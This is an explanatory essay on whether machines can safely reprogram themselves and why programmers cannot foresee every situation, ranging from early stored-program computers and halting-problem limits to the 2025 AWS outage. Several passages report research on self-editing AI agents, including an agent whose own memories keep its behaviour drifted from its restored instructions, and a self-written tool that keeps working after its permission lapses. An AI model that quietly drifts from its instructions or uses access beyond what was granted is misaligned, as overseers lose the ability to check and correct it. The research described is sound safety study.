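# Can a Machine Safely Reprogram Itself, and Why Can Programmers Not Foresee Everything?

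## What does it mean for a machine to reprogram part of itself?

A self-modifying machine is a computer system that changes its own code, tools, instructions or weights (the numbers inside a neural network that determine its outputs) while it is in use, so that it behaves differently afterwards. The idea is as old as the electronic computer, though for most of that time programmers considered it bad practice. It matters more now because AI systems can write programs, including the ones they run on. One common argument for letting them modify themselves is that programmers cannot list beforehand every contingency (a situation that may come up, whether or not they thought of it), so a system should be able to alter itself when a new one arises. One can doubt both that a machine can keep working through its own changes and that the limits of human foresight force it to go beyond what its makers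 gave it.

### Instructions stored as numbers

Programs on the earliest large computers could not access their own instructions. Operators set up ENIAC, an American machine for calculating artillery tables, by re-routing cables and setting switches, which could take three weeks. The Harvard Mark I read its instructions from punched tape, and the staff sometimes glued the ends of the tape into a loop to repeat a block of instructions.

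Copeland and Sommaruga (2015), in *The Stored-Program Universal Computer*, trace the idea of keeping a program in memory in the same form as its data to a 1936 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. In 1945 John von Neumann set out a design for an electronic version in a draft report on a planned computer called EDVAC. On 21 June 1948 a small machine in Manchester, nicknamed Baby, ran what most histories count as the first stored program. Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, point out that a converted ENIAC had run programs from memory a little earlier. That memory was read-only, however, so the programs could not rewrite themselves.

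If the memory is writable, one instruction can change another. Suppose every memory cell holds a four-digit number. In an instruction, the first digit gives the operation and the other three give the cell to use, so 5100 means "add the number in cell 100 to the total". The following program adds up a table of numbers that starts in cell 100.

```
Cell 1:  5100   add the number in cell 100 to the total
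Cell 2:  7001   increase the number in cell 1 by one
Cell 3:  9001   go back to cell 1
```

On the first pass the machine fetches the number in cell 100. The instruction in cell 2 then raises 5100 to 5101, so the next pass fetches cell 101, and so on through the table. Nothing stops the program at the end of the table, so it goes on adding whatever numbers lie beyond it, with no sign of an error. The 900th pass raises the instruction from 5999 to 6000, and the machine then carries out operation 6, whatever that is, instead of adding.

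Changes of this sort would have been routine on the EDVAC as designed in 1945. As Haigh and colleagues explain, changing the address inside an instruction was the design's only way to step through a table, end a loop or choose between two branches. Von Neumann limited such changes by using one bit in each word of memory to mark the word as instruction or data. A transfer into an instruction could overwrite only its address, so the program above could change its 100 but never its 5. Turing's design of the same year, by contrast, allowed arithmetic on whole instructions. In a lecture on it, he imagined that after the machine had run for some time "the instructions would have altered out of all recognition". Later designs, including the one from von Neumann's group at Princeton, dropped the marker bit.

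Self-modification then became less common for practical reasons. Computers gained special instructions for branching, and the Manchester Mark 1 introduced a register that let programs step through tables without changing their own code. Programs became shorter, faster and easier to debug. Most programming languages removed the ability altogether, and it survived mainly in systems software, since a program that loads other programs has to write instructions into memory.

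In *A Software Architecture for A.I. Systems Based on Self-Modifying Software Individuals* (2003), the Swedish computer scientist Erik Sandewall described the usual attitude toward self-modifying programs as disdain close to a taboo. He observed that the taboo conflicts with everyday practice, because if all the software on a computer counts as one program, that program modifies itself whenever it installs something. This is true, but it makes nearly every computer self-modifying, so his formal definition is more useful. A computation starts from a system state *s*, which contains the programs and the lasting data, and a working state *w*, which contains temporary data. Each command *c* turns the pair (*s*, *w*) into a new pair (*s′*, *w′*). When the computation ends, *w′* disappears and *s′* remains. A program has modified itself if it has changed the programs in *s*, but not if it has changed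 only *w*.

The same test works for today's AI systems. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) count a change only if it persists and alters how the system acts later. Following an instruction once and then forgetting it does not count.

### What a modern system can change

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers rather than from rules that somebody wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as layers of simple connected units. The numbers, called weights, are the strengths of the connections, and training adjusts them when the network makes mistakes. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text. On its own, it only continues or answers the text it receives.

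An agent is a program that works on a task over many steps, and it now usually calls a language model at each step. The software around the model is called the scaffold. *SIA* (2026) lists its usual parts: a fixed text placed before every request to the model, code that runs programs or opens files when the model requests it, and code that extracts the final answer from the model's reply. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Many self-modifying systems use a benchmark score to decide whether a change was an improvement. This is a weakness because benchmark results often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

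These pieces give a system several layers it might change, which differ a good deal in how long a change lasts and how well a person can read or reverse it.

| Layer | Example of a change | How long it lasts | How readable | How reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | A longer time limit for each task | One session, unless saved | Fully | Reset the value |
| Stored notes | A lesson from a failed task | Until someone deletes it | The words are clear, their influence less so | Deletion is easy, but later notes may build on the deleted one |
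| Tools and scaffold code | A new tool, or new standing instructions | Until the next edit | Line by line | Restore a saved copy |
| Weights | Further training on the system's own experience | Permanent unless someone intervenes | Hardly, except through behaviour | Restore a saved copy of the weights |
| The procedure that makes changes | A new way of choosing what to fix | Through all later versions | Line by line, though its effects appear only in later changes | Restore a saved copy and discard the changes made since |

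Stored notes can count as reprogramming for a language model because a sentence in plain English can work as an instruction. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes an agent that fails because it sends a date in the wrong format to another program. A second agent reads the log, finds the cause and writes a short lesson. When a similar task comes up, the system adds the lesson to the model's input, and the model's behaviour changes although its weights have not. As in the stored-program design of 1945, there is little separation between instructions and data.

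Changes to tools and code are easier to see. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, writes small programs for things it has learned to do, tests them and keeps them in a library. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts this at the safe end of self-improvement because a person can inspect a stored skill and remove it. Replacing code while a program is using it is harder. Changing the weights is different again. Tallam (2026) writes in *Layered Mutability* that an edit to an agent's written self-description "alters the instruction", while an edit to the weights "alters the interpreter of the instruction".

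The last part is the procedure that makes the changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents edit copies of themselves, and the system keeps the working copies in an archive. A fixed, handwritten step works out what to improve next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved that step into the program that the agent may edit. A bad change to that step can spoil every change that follows. The agent still could not edit the language model's weights, the tests or, in the main experiments, the rule for picking which version to edit next.

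Which layer deserves the most worry? Tallam proposes a score for how hard a layer is to govern:

*g* = *μ* · *c* · (1 − *r*) / (*o* + 0.05)

Here *μ* is how often the layer changes, *c* how strongly it affects the rest, *r* how reversible it is and *o* how observable, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The self-description scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and weights 0.90. Tallam chose the inputs by hand to illustrate the idea, so only the rough order is meaningful. Even that order is open to dispute at the low end, because *The Hitchhiker's Guide* rates an agent's editing of its own standing instructions as high risk, above the writing of new skills. Tallam's formula gives such edits a low score because a person can read and revert them, but an edited instruction takes effect the next time the agent loads it, possibly long before anyone reads it.

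### Who starts the change

A person, a fixed rule or the system's own judgement may start a change. A person starts one when, for example, an engineer installs an update. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) describes a fixed rule in the Darwin Gödel Machine. If at least 10% of an agent's test tasks ended with an empty answer, the program assigned the goal "solve empty patches" with a probability of one in four. A hyperagent uses its own judgement. The part that makes edits receives the location of its own code, the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left, and it chooses what to change.

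In practice these mix. The hyperagent chooses the change, but the program around it controls when the editing happens. Tallam's agent did not control its self-description but did choose which conversations to store in memory. Gao and colleagues call learning "passive" if only outside data or schedules trigger it and "active" if the system initiates it. They describe full autonomy without human intervention as an aspiration rather than the norm. The difference matters in unforeseen situations because a fixed rule responds only to the signs its author wrote into it, although a broad sign, such as any failed test, can reveal problems the author never imagined.

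### Five grades of failure

"System failure" can mean quite different things once a system edits itself, so it helps to separate five grades, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to notice.

1. The system no longer runs. A mistake in one line of the scaffold can be enough.
2. The system runs but can no longer modify itself. Zhang and colleagues gave their first hyperagent two tools, one for typing commands to the computer and one for reading and editing files. A version that broke both could still answer questions with a single call to the model, but it could never repair itself. A change that avoids this grade and the one before it is a viable change.
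3. The system loses abilities it had. Each such loss is a regression.
4. The system fails silently: it keeps running, gives wrong results and reports nothing wrong. The adding program behaves this way once it has passed the end of its table.
5. The system works but no longer respects its purpose or its limits.

The grades overlap because a regression can also be silent, for example when an overall score hides it. In He's analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The score barely changes, so someone who watches only the score would miss the six new failures. Some of those failures are probably due to chance, because each agent took the test only once and the same agent can score differently on a second try. Forgetting is a familiar problem in a model's weights, but changes to other parts of an agent can also cause regressions.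 *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) looks for lost abilities in an agent's workflow, skills and memory as well as in its model.

A system can fall into the last grade without a new mistake in its code, because its limits depend partly on what people have permitted. For example, an agent might write itself a tool for reading customer files during a job where it has permission to read them. The tool passes every test. On the next job the agent does not have that permission, but the tool still works. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports experiments on whether an earlier evaluation is still sufficient when the conditions of authorization change.

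An experiment by Tallam shows how a machine can pass the first grade but fail the last. The agent began with a self-description that called for careful reasoning and openness about uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers with few caveats, and let the agent build up memories from users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. The agent faced five tasks in which haste could do harm, such as rolling out a security patch on incomplete information and approving a supplier contract. A second language model scored the answers.

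The agent ran throughout and answered every task. The original agent had scored 2.0 on decisive brevity, and the altered one 7.0. After the restoration the score was 5.4, so about two thirds of the shift remained ((5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68). Agreement with the agent's own written description had been 7.0 at every earlier stage and fell to 3.6. The original and restored agents had the same description and differed only in their memories, so the memories, which were the part the agent had chosen to store, must account for the gap.

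The experiment is small, with five tasks, one family of models and a judge from that same family, so the 0.68 can't be used to predict how other agents would behave. It is still a clear enough example. Anyone checking the agent would have found it running, with the careful instructions in place.

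## Why can programmers not anticipate every contingency?

The arguments that programmers cannot anticipate everything vary a lot in strength. Some prove less than people think, because a programmer who cannot list every situation may still be able to write a program that handles them all.

### Too many combinations

Suppose that 60 conditions matter to a system, such as whether a valve is open or whether a message has arrived, and that each is either true or false. The conditions can combine in 2⁶⁰ ways, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A computer that tested a million combinations a second would need about 36,500 years to test them all. Sixty conditions is not many for a real system, and each additional one doubles the time. Timing adds more possibilities. If two programs take 30 steps each and work on the same data, their steps can interleave in about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ orders.

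A program can still handle every combination correctly, even though nobody can list or test them all. Two 30-digit binary numbers have 60 yes/no digits between them, which makes 2⁶⁰ possible pairs, and a simple adding circuit gets every pair right. Its designer never looked at most of them, but the same rule for carrying applies in every column, so a short proof covers all the pairs.

The argument is much older than computers. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus quotes a version by Descartes, who held that reason works in all sorts of situations, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each action, so no machine could contain enough devices for "all the occurrences of life". Dreyfus, a philosopher who doubted most of the claims of early AI research, was not convinced. He replied that a modern computer can be in so many different states that it could in principle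 respond to what looks like an indefinite number of situations. The adding circuit suggests a simpler reply, that one arrangement of parts can serve for any number of occasions.

In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby turned a similar idea into the law of requisite variety, which limits how well a regulator can hold something steady against disturbances. If the same response never produces the same outcome for two different disturbances, a regulator with *R* responses that faces *D* disturbances cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *D*/*R*. Ten disturbances and three responses leave at least four outcomes, so if only one is acceptable, the regulator will sometimes fail. To guarantee a single outcome, it needs at least as many responses as disturbances.

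This is a theorem, but its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption. A thermostat has two responses, heating on and heating off, and it copes with cold nights, open windows and poor insulation because the same response corrects all three. The relevant number is how many different responses the situations require, which can be far smaller than the number of situations but still larger than the designer thought. If the building catches fire, for example, neither of the thermostat's responses helps.

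General rules are therefore a good reply to the counting argument wherever somebody has found them. *Building Robust Systems* (Sussman, 2007) defines a robust system as one that behaves acceptably in more situations than its designers anticipated, and cites the Internet, which grew from a small network to a global one without a new design. Sussman also admitted that programmers did not know how to achieve this in general, and wrote that when a system turned out to be robust to new requirements, it was an accident.

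### Failures too rare for testing to find

A programmer who cannot test every combination can test a random sample and estimate how often the program fails, but showing that failures are very rare takes many tests. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out only a risk above about 3%, which is still a high risk if the complication is death.

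Software that keeps an aircraft in the air is typically required to fail less than once in 10⁹ hours. Showing this takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing without a failure, which is 342,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a study for NASA, Butler and Finelli examined the main methods that might reduce the testing needed and rejected them. Their target was even stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission.

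The first candidate method was to extrapolate from the bugs programmers had already fixed. In one earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach was to have three teams write the program separately and let the three versions vote. How much this helps depends on whether the versions fail independently. If they did, and each failed once in a million runs, two would fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing cannot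 establish independence at the level required either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the versions would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If they actually failed together once in 10⁷ hours, the system would fail about a thousand times as often as its makers believed, and a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal it.

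One exception is a system that receives one input a day but that engineers can test at ten inputs a second, which would need only about 16 months of testing to meet the same target. Butler and Finelli thought such systems too slow to count as real-time control. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the reliability levels that one can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

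I would be hard to avoid this argument where a single failure kills people.

Testing is practical for a system that may fail once in 10,000 hours, because 30,000 hours without a failure are enough, and a hundred machines can complete those in under two weeks. Whatever the permitted failure rate, the tests must resemble the conditions of use, because a clean record is no evidence about conditions that never came up during testing. Strictly speaking, a self-modification also resets the count to zero, because the hours of testing belong to the earlier version.

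### Conditions nobody thinks to mention

Counting and sampling both start from a known set of conditions, but in practice that set is usually incomplete. In *Circumscription*, the computer scientist John McCarthy gives the example of crossing a river by rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. One can add conditions until the rule for using a rowboat is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another. McCarthy calls this the qualification problem. He imagines an annoying listener who responds to a river-crossing puzzle with possibilities it doesn't exclude, proposing a bridge, then a helicopter, and objecting to the official solution because a sea monster might swallow the boat.

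McCarthy's answer was to stop listing conditions and adopt a default: the boat will work unless something prevents it, and nothing prevents it unless the known facts imply that something does. He expressed this as a formula. Let *A*(*P*) be the known facts about the things *P* that prevent the crossing, and let Φ be any other candidate for the set of such things:

[*A*(Φ) ∧ ∀*x* (Φ(*x*) → *P*(*x*))] → ∀*x* (*P*(*x*) → Φ(*x*))

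In words, if a set Φ fits the facts and lies wholly inside *P*, then *P* contains nothing beyond Φ. *P* therefore contains only the obstacles that the facts require. In ordinary logic a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion, but here it can. For example, if the program is told that the boat leaks, it withdraws its conclusion that the boat will work.

The default lets a program act without a complete list of conditions, but it is still a guess. McCarthy writes that in a puzzle it works as a rule of inference, but "in life it is a rule of conjecture". When the facts omit an obstacle, the program proceeds as if there were none, which can lead to a silent failure. The qualification problem is an observation about open situations rather than a theorem. It doesn't apply to chess, for example, where the list of conditions for a legal move is complete.

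The frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, one for painting an object and one for moving it. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it into the garden, the two rules alone do not imply that it is still blue, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. One can add a statement for each property that an action does not change, but 100 actions and 500 properties would need nearly 50,000 statements. Researchers have largely solved this technical problem, again by using a default assumption that a property stays the same unless there is evidence that it changed.

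A wider version of the problem remains unsolved. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard should update its record of where the cup is. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The robot can't re-examine its whole record after each movement, so it needs a way to pick out what is relevant, and relevance depends on the task. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that there is no limit, in advance, on what might be relevant.

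Language models have weakened this argument in practice, since they often pick out what matters without explicit rules of relevance. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, asked 13 models to guide a visitor to a library through a city with a broken-down car, flowering mimosas and an apartment building about to collapse. Several commercial models scored consistently well. The test was small, with five attempts per model, and the prompt listed every fact the models needed, so they had to choose the relevant facts but not think of missing ones. *ProRAC* (2025) connects language models' errors in reasoning about actions with these old problems. Some models overlooked indirect effects, like that of the spoon, and some invented preconditions that were not in the task. Models have improved a great deal since both studies, but their better guesses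 about what matters still do not provide a complete list.

### A proof covers only the model

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who met to assess the threat doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) uses the incident to argue that a mathematical proof that the program was correct would not have prevented the alarm.

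A proof of correctness compares a specification, which describes what the program should achieve, with the program, which describes how to achieve it. Both rest on a simplified model of the world. The proof establishes that the program meets the specification, but not that the model fits the world. If nobody put the moon into the model, a flawless proof would have left it out too. For this reason Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, wanted his colleagues to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

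A specification can also fail to capture its author's intention in pure arithmetic. Smith imagines a program that must split a number *C* into factors *A* and *B*, with the specification *A* × *B* = *C*. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification. If the author then excludes 1, the program may return −1 and −14. The gaps are larger with physical things. A buyer ordering refrigerators might specify the temperature, power consumption and price, but not that the refrigerator shouldn't throw objects across the room when someone opens the door.

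This seems to me the strongest of the arguments,

 because it applies to any system that acts on a simplified picture of the world, however carefully its makers work. It applies to people too, as Smith emphasises. His remedy is experience: people trust programs mainly because the programs have worked for a long time in the place where they have to work. Simulation is no substitute, since a simulation is built on a model and can leave out the same moon. One part of the essay has dated. Smith wrote that computer programs have no common sense, whereas a language model today can supply many of the assumptions that a buyer of refrigerators leaves unstated.

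Legal contracts, Smith notes, depend on the same unstated background. Beginning in the 1980s, Oliver Hart and other economists developed a theory of such incomplete contracts. Two parties cannot write a clause for every event, partly because they can't foresee them all and partly because so many clauses would cost too much to write and enforce. They can instead agree on who decides when something comes up that the contract does not mention, often the owner of the asset involved. Software needs a similar arrangement, and the decision may fall to an operator, a default rule or the system itself. But the parties to a contract can usually take time to renegotiate, while a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second.

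### No program can check all programs

Even if programmers knew everything about the world, they would still face a limit on predicting their own programs. Suppose a checker could always report correctly whether any given program will eventually stop, or halt, on any given input. Someone could then write a program *G* that takes the code of a program *p* and uses the checker to find out whether *p* halts when it receives its own code. *G* runs forever if the checker reports that *p* halts, and halts if the checker reports that *p* runs forever. When *G* receives its own code, it does the opposite of whatever the checker reports about it, so the checker is wrong. Therefore, no such checker can exist. Turing proved this result, the unsolvability of the halting problem, in the 1930s.

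The same limit applies to checking whether programs are safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that first runs another program out of sight and, if that one halts, performs a forbidden action. The combined program is safe exactly when the hidden one never halts, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, had proved more generally that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem does not cover properties of how the code is written. For example, a checker can easily decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states (*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and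 Dynamic*, 2026).

The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about all programs. People can still prove things about particular programs, and a checker may reject whatever it cannot prove safe. Pérez-Acle cites eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. Its checker rejects some harmless programs along with the dangerous ones. Even a short, readable program can be hard to check. One of Pérez-Acle's programs searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when he wrote in November 2026.

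Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to them. A program with *m* bits of memory must repeat an earlier state within 2*ᵐ* steps, and after that it can do nothing new. For 60 bits, at a million steps a second, that again means waiting up to 36,500 years. Pérez-Acle also proves that an always-correct checker for programs of *m* bits needs nearly *m* bits itself. To check every possible replacement of its own size perfectly, a machine would need almost all its memory for the checker.

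To measure how often the difficulty arises, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% performed the forbidden action. Among the longest programs, with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30% of those that performed it. A 128-step test missed none at any length. Nobody writes programs at random, so these percentages don't carry over to real software, but they suggest that the worst cases come from programs designed to defeat the checker. The halting problem has less to do with unforeseen situations than the other arguments do, although people often cite it as the reason programmers can't foresee everything. Even if the program at Thule had been perfectly predictable, it could still have mistaken the moon for missiles.

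### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other organisations. On 19 and 20 October 2025 a fault in its automation disrupted much of its Northern Virginia region for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the fault to the timing of two programs that were both updating an address list.

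DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that translates names into numerical addresses. The addresses change as machines are added and removed, so AWS automated the updates. A program called the Planner produces lists of addresses, called plans, and three copies of a program called the Enactor write them into the directory. The copies run independently in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

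1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's regional address and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and that check was now out of date.
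5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was by then in use. DynamoDB's name no longer led to any address, and the inconsistent records prevented every Enactor from applying another plan.

The automation could not fix this, so engineers repaired it by hand. They found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the directory after a little over two and a half hours.

By then a second problem had built up in EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. EC2 keeps a short lease on each of its physical servers and renews it through checks that need the DynamoDB database. The leases ran out during the outage. When the database came back, EC2 had so many to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and the retries made the queue longer. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers slowed the incoming work and restarted selected machines until the queue cleared.

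AWS's customer support site had a smaller failure the same night. Its designers had built it to bypass an account system if that system stopped responding. They had not planned for the system to respond with invalid data, and when it did, the site locked out legitimate customers.

The main fault arose from an order of events that AWS calls unlikely, one of an enormous number of possible orders, and no machine had to break for it to occur. The case fits both the counting argument and the reply to it. Programmers have known about faults of this type, called race conditions, for decades. The designers had not foreseen this particular sequence, but they could still have blocked it by making the Enactor check the plan's age in the same step as it wrote the plan. The old plan then could not have replaced the new one in any order of events. The extra Enactors, which AWS had added for reliability,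 also made the race possible.

### Restricting the conditions, or stopping

When no general rule is available, designers can reduce the number of situations a system will meet. A lift needs no rules for pedestrians because its shaft keeps them out. Designers can also simplify the system itself. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal proof is practical only for systems whose designers have planned for it, and that a reliability analysis has to keep the number of interacting components low. But a system limited in these ways does less, and designers cannot control some parts of its surroundings, such as the moon rising over a missile radar.

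The other approach is to let the system stop when it cannot handle its situation. Engineers call a fallback condition like this a safe state. The single rule "stop if any reading leaves its normal range" covers many causes that nobody has listed. It works only if the problem shows up in the readings and stopping is safe, which it isn't for an aircraft in flight. AWS did this after the outage by switching off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the race condition.

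An automatic stop can also encounter a situation its designers did not expect. During the outage, AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across many machines, tested those machines and withdrew any that failed. Some new machines were healthy but failed the test because they had come into service before their network settings reached them. The load balancers withdrew this working capacity while customers were short of it, and engineers turned off part of the mechanism to get it back. AWS then announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove, whatever the reason for the failed tests.

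## Does an unforeseen situation force a machine to act beyond its original code?

People often conclude from the limits of foresight that a machine must be able to reprogram itself. The argument has more steps than it first appears to:

1. Programmers cannot foresee every situation a machine will meet.
2. A machine that works for long enough will therefore meet a situation nobody foresaw.
3. Its code contains no suitable response to that situation.
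4. Without a suitable response in its code, the machine must either fail or act beyond its code.
5. To act beyond its code, a machine has to change that code.
6. So a machine that is to keep working must be able to change its own code.

Premises 1 and 2 hold for a machine in open surroundings, such as a city street, but they are doubtful for a lift. Premise 3 does not follow from them, because a general rule, like the adding circuit's, can cover situations nobody thought about.

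Premise 3 also conflicts with the conclusion. The part of a program that rewrites the rest is original code too. It has to detect that something is wrong, find a cause and choose a change, all in a situation its author did not foresee. If original code never contained anything suitable for such situations, it would not contain a suitable way to rewrite itself, and self-modifying machines would fail too. They can work only if a programmer has written a procedure general enough to handle problems he or she never imagined. But if such procedures are possible, some may handle the situation without rewriting any code. Rewriting could still sometimes be the best general procedure available, but that is a weaker claim.

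### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

Premises 4 and 5 depend on what "beyond its code" means, which people were arguing about before anyone had built a computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of a paper on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In *Notes by the Translator*, which she added to the paper, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her wording limits the machine to what people can instruct it to do, but they may still be unable to foresee the result.

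Turing thought a machine could learn. In a February 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), the computer he had designed in 1945, he told the London Mathematical Society that "what we want is a machine that can learn from experience". Copeland, who edited the lecture for *The Essential Turing*, also quotes Turing's proposed mechanism, letting the machine alter its own instructions. Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who learns much from a teacher and adds much more by independent work.

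In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out the consequences of what he had told them to do. He thought philosophers and mathematicians often made the mistake of assuming that a person who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. He also replied that one could write a fairly simple program, like the mind of a child, and then educate it. Its teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it.

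These replies answer different versions of the objection, because a machine could go beyond its code in at least three senses:

- It does something the programmer did not foresee. A completely fixed program can do this. Few people who write a program to find the millionth prime number know what it will print.
- It follows instructions or weights that the programmer did not write. This happens when a machine learns or edits itself.
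- It does something that the initial program does not determine, so that even a person with unlimited time and a perfect copy of the program could not have worked it out.

### Wiener, Samuel and a program that learned checkers

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). It scored a position by measuring several features, multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel explained that he had given the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features, but not the correct weights. After 8 or 10 hours of play, it could beat him.

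In a simplified case, a program scores each move in a game on two features, pieces won and mobility, which is the change in the player's number of possible moves. One move wins a piece but reduces mobility by four, and another wins nothing but increases it by two. If a piece has a weight of 1 and mobility a weight of 0, the moves score 1 and 0, and the program takes the piece. If experience raises the weight on mobility to 0.3, the scores become −0.2 and 0.6, and the program chooses the other move, even though nobody edited the scoring formula or wrote the number 0.3.

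Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he used checkers programs of this kind to attack the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He argued that learning machines show originality in their tactics and even in how they weigh different considerations, although a person chose those considerations. He accepted that people might in principle understand any machine eventually, but he worried that they might understand it too late because the machine works faster than they do.

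Samuel replied in *Science* four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces extracts in which he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out that has not been put in. In his view, any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

Much of this dispute comes from using "beyond the code" in different senses. Wiener was right that the program did things its author had not foreseen, using weights its author had not written, but Samuel was also right that the program's rules and the games it played determined those weights. If a program learns only by playing against itself, as Samuel's did for part of its training, even the games follow from the initial program and any random numbers it uses. The weights are then "put in" only in the sense that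 the millionth prime is put into a program that finds primes, where the code determines the result even if the programmer doesn't know it.

They still disagreed about danger. Samuel found the lack of an independent will reassuring, but the dangers in Wiener's examples do not depend on one. Wiener describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because it has made an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy. The program follows its instructions throughout and need not change any of its own code. Wiener had the better argument on this point, but Samuel did not accept it. In a review for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified", although he agreed that computers had taken on far more work with information than Wiener once expected.

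### How fixed code can imitate code that changes

A program that never changes can do everything a self-modifying program does, even if the self-modifying program can rewrite any part of itself and so could turn into any other program. The reasoning goes back to Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), which describes a universal machine that can imitate any other machine if its memory contains a description of that machine.

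Take the three-line program that adds up a table by raising its own instruction from 5100 to 5101 and so on. Store it in ordinary memory as a list of numbers. Then write an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions of another program, and store it in read-only memory, where nothing can change it. The interpreter repeats four steps:

1. Read the number in the current cell of the list.
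2. Separate its first digit from the other three.
3. Carry out the operation that the first digit stands for: add if it is 5, increase a cell by one if it is 7, jump if it is 9, and so on for the other operations.
4. Go to the next cell, or to the cell that a jump instruction gave.

When 5100 becomes 5101, an entry in the list changes and the interpreter stays the same. It produces the same total as the original machine on every pass and goes wrong in the same way after the 900th.

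The argument works for any self-modifying program. Let *p*ₜ be the text of the program after *t* steps, *d*ₜ its data and *x*ₜ whatever arrives from outside at that step. The processor works by a fixed rule *F*:

(*p*ₜ₊₁, *d*ₜ₊₁) = *F*(*p*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

*F* stays the same even when the program *p* changes, so an interpreter with fixed code can apply *F* to the pair (*p*, *d*) and go through the same states as the machine. Since every step applies *F*, the state after *t* steps depends only on *p*₀, *d*₀ and the inputs *x*₀ to *x*ₜ₋₁. If the machine makes random choices, the random numbers count as inputs.

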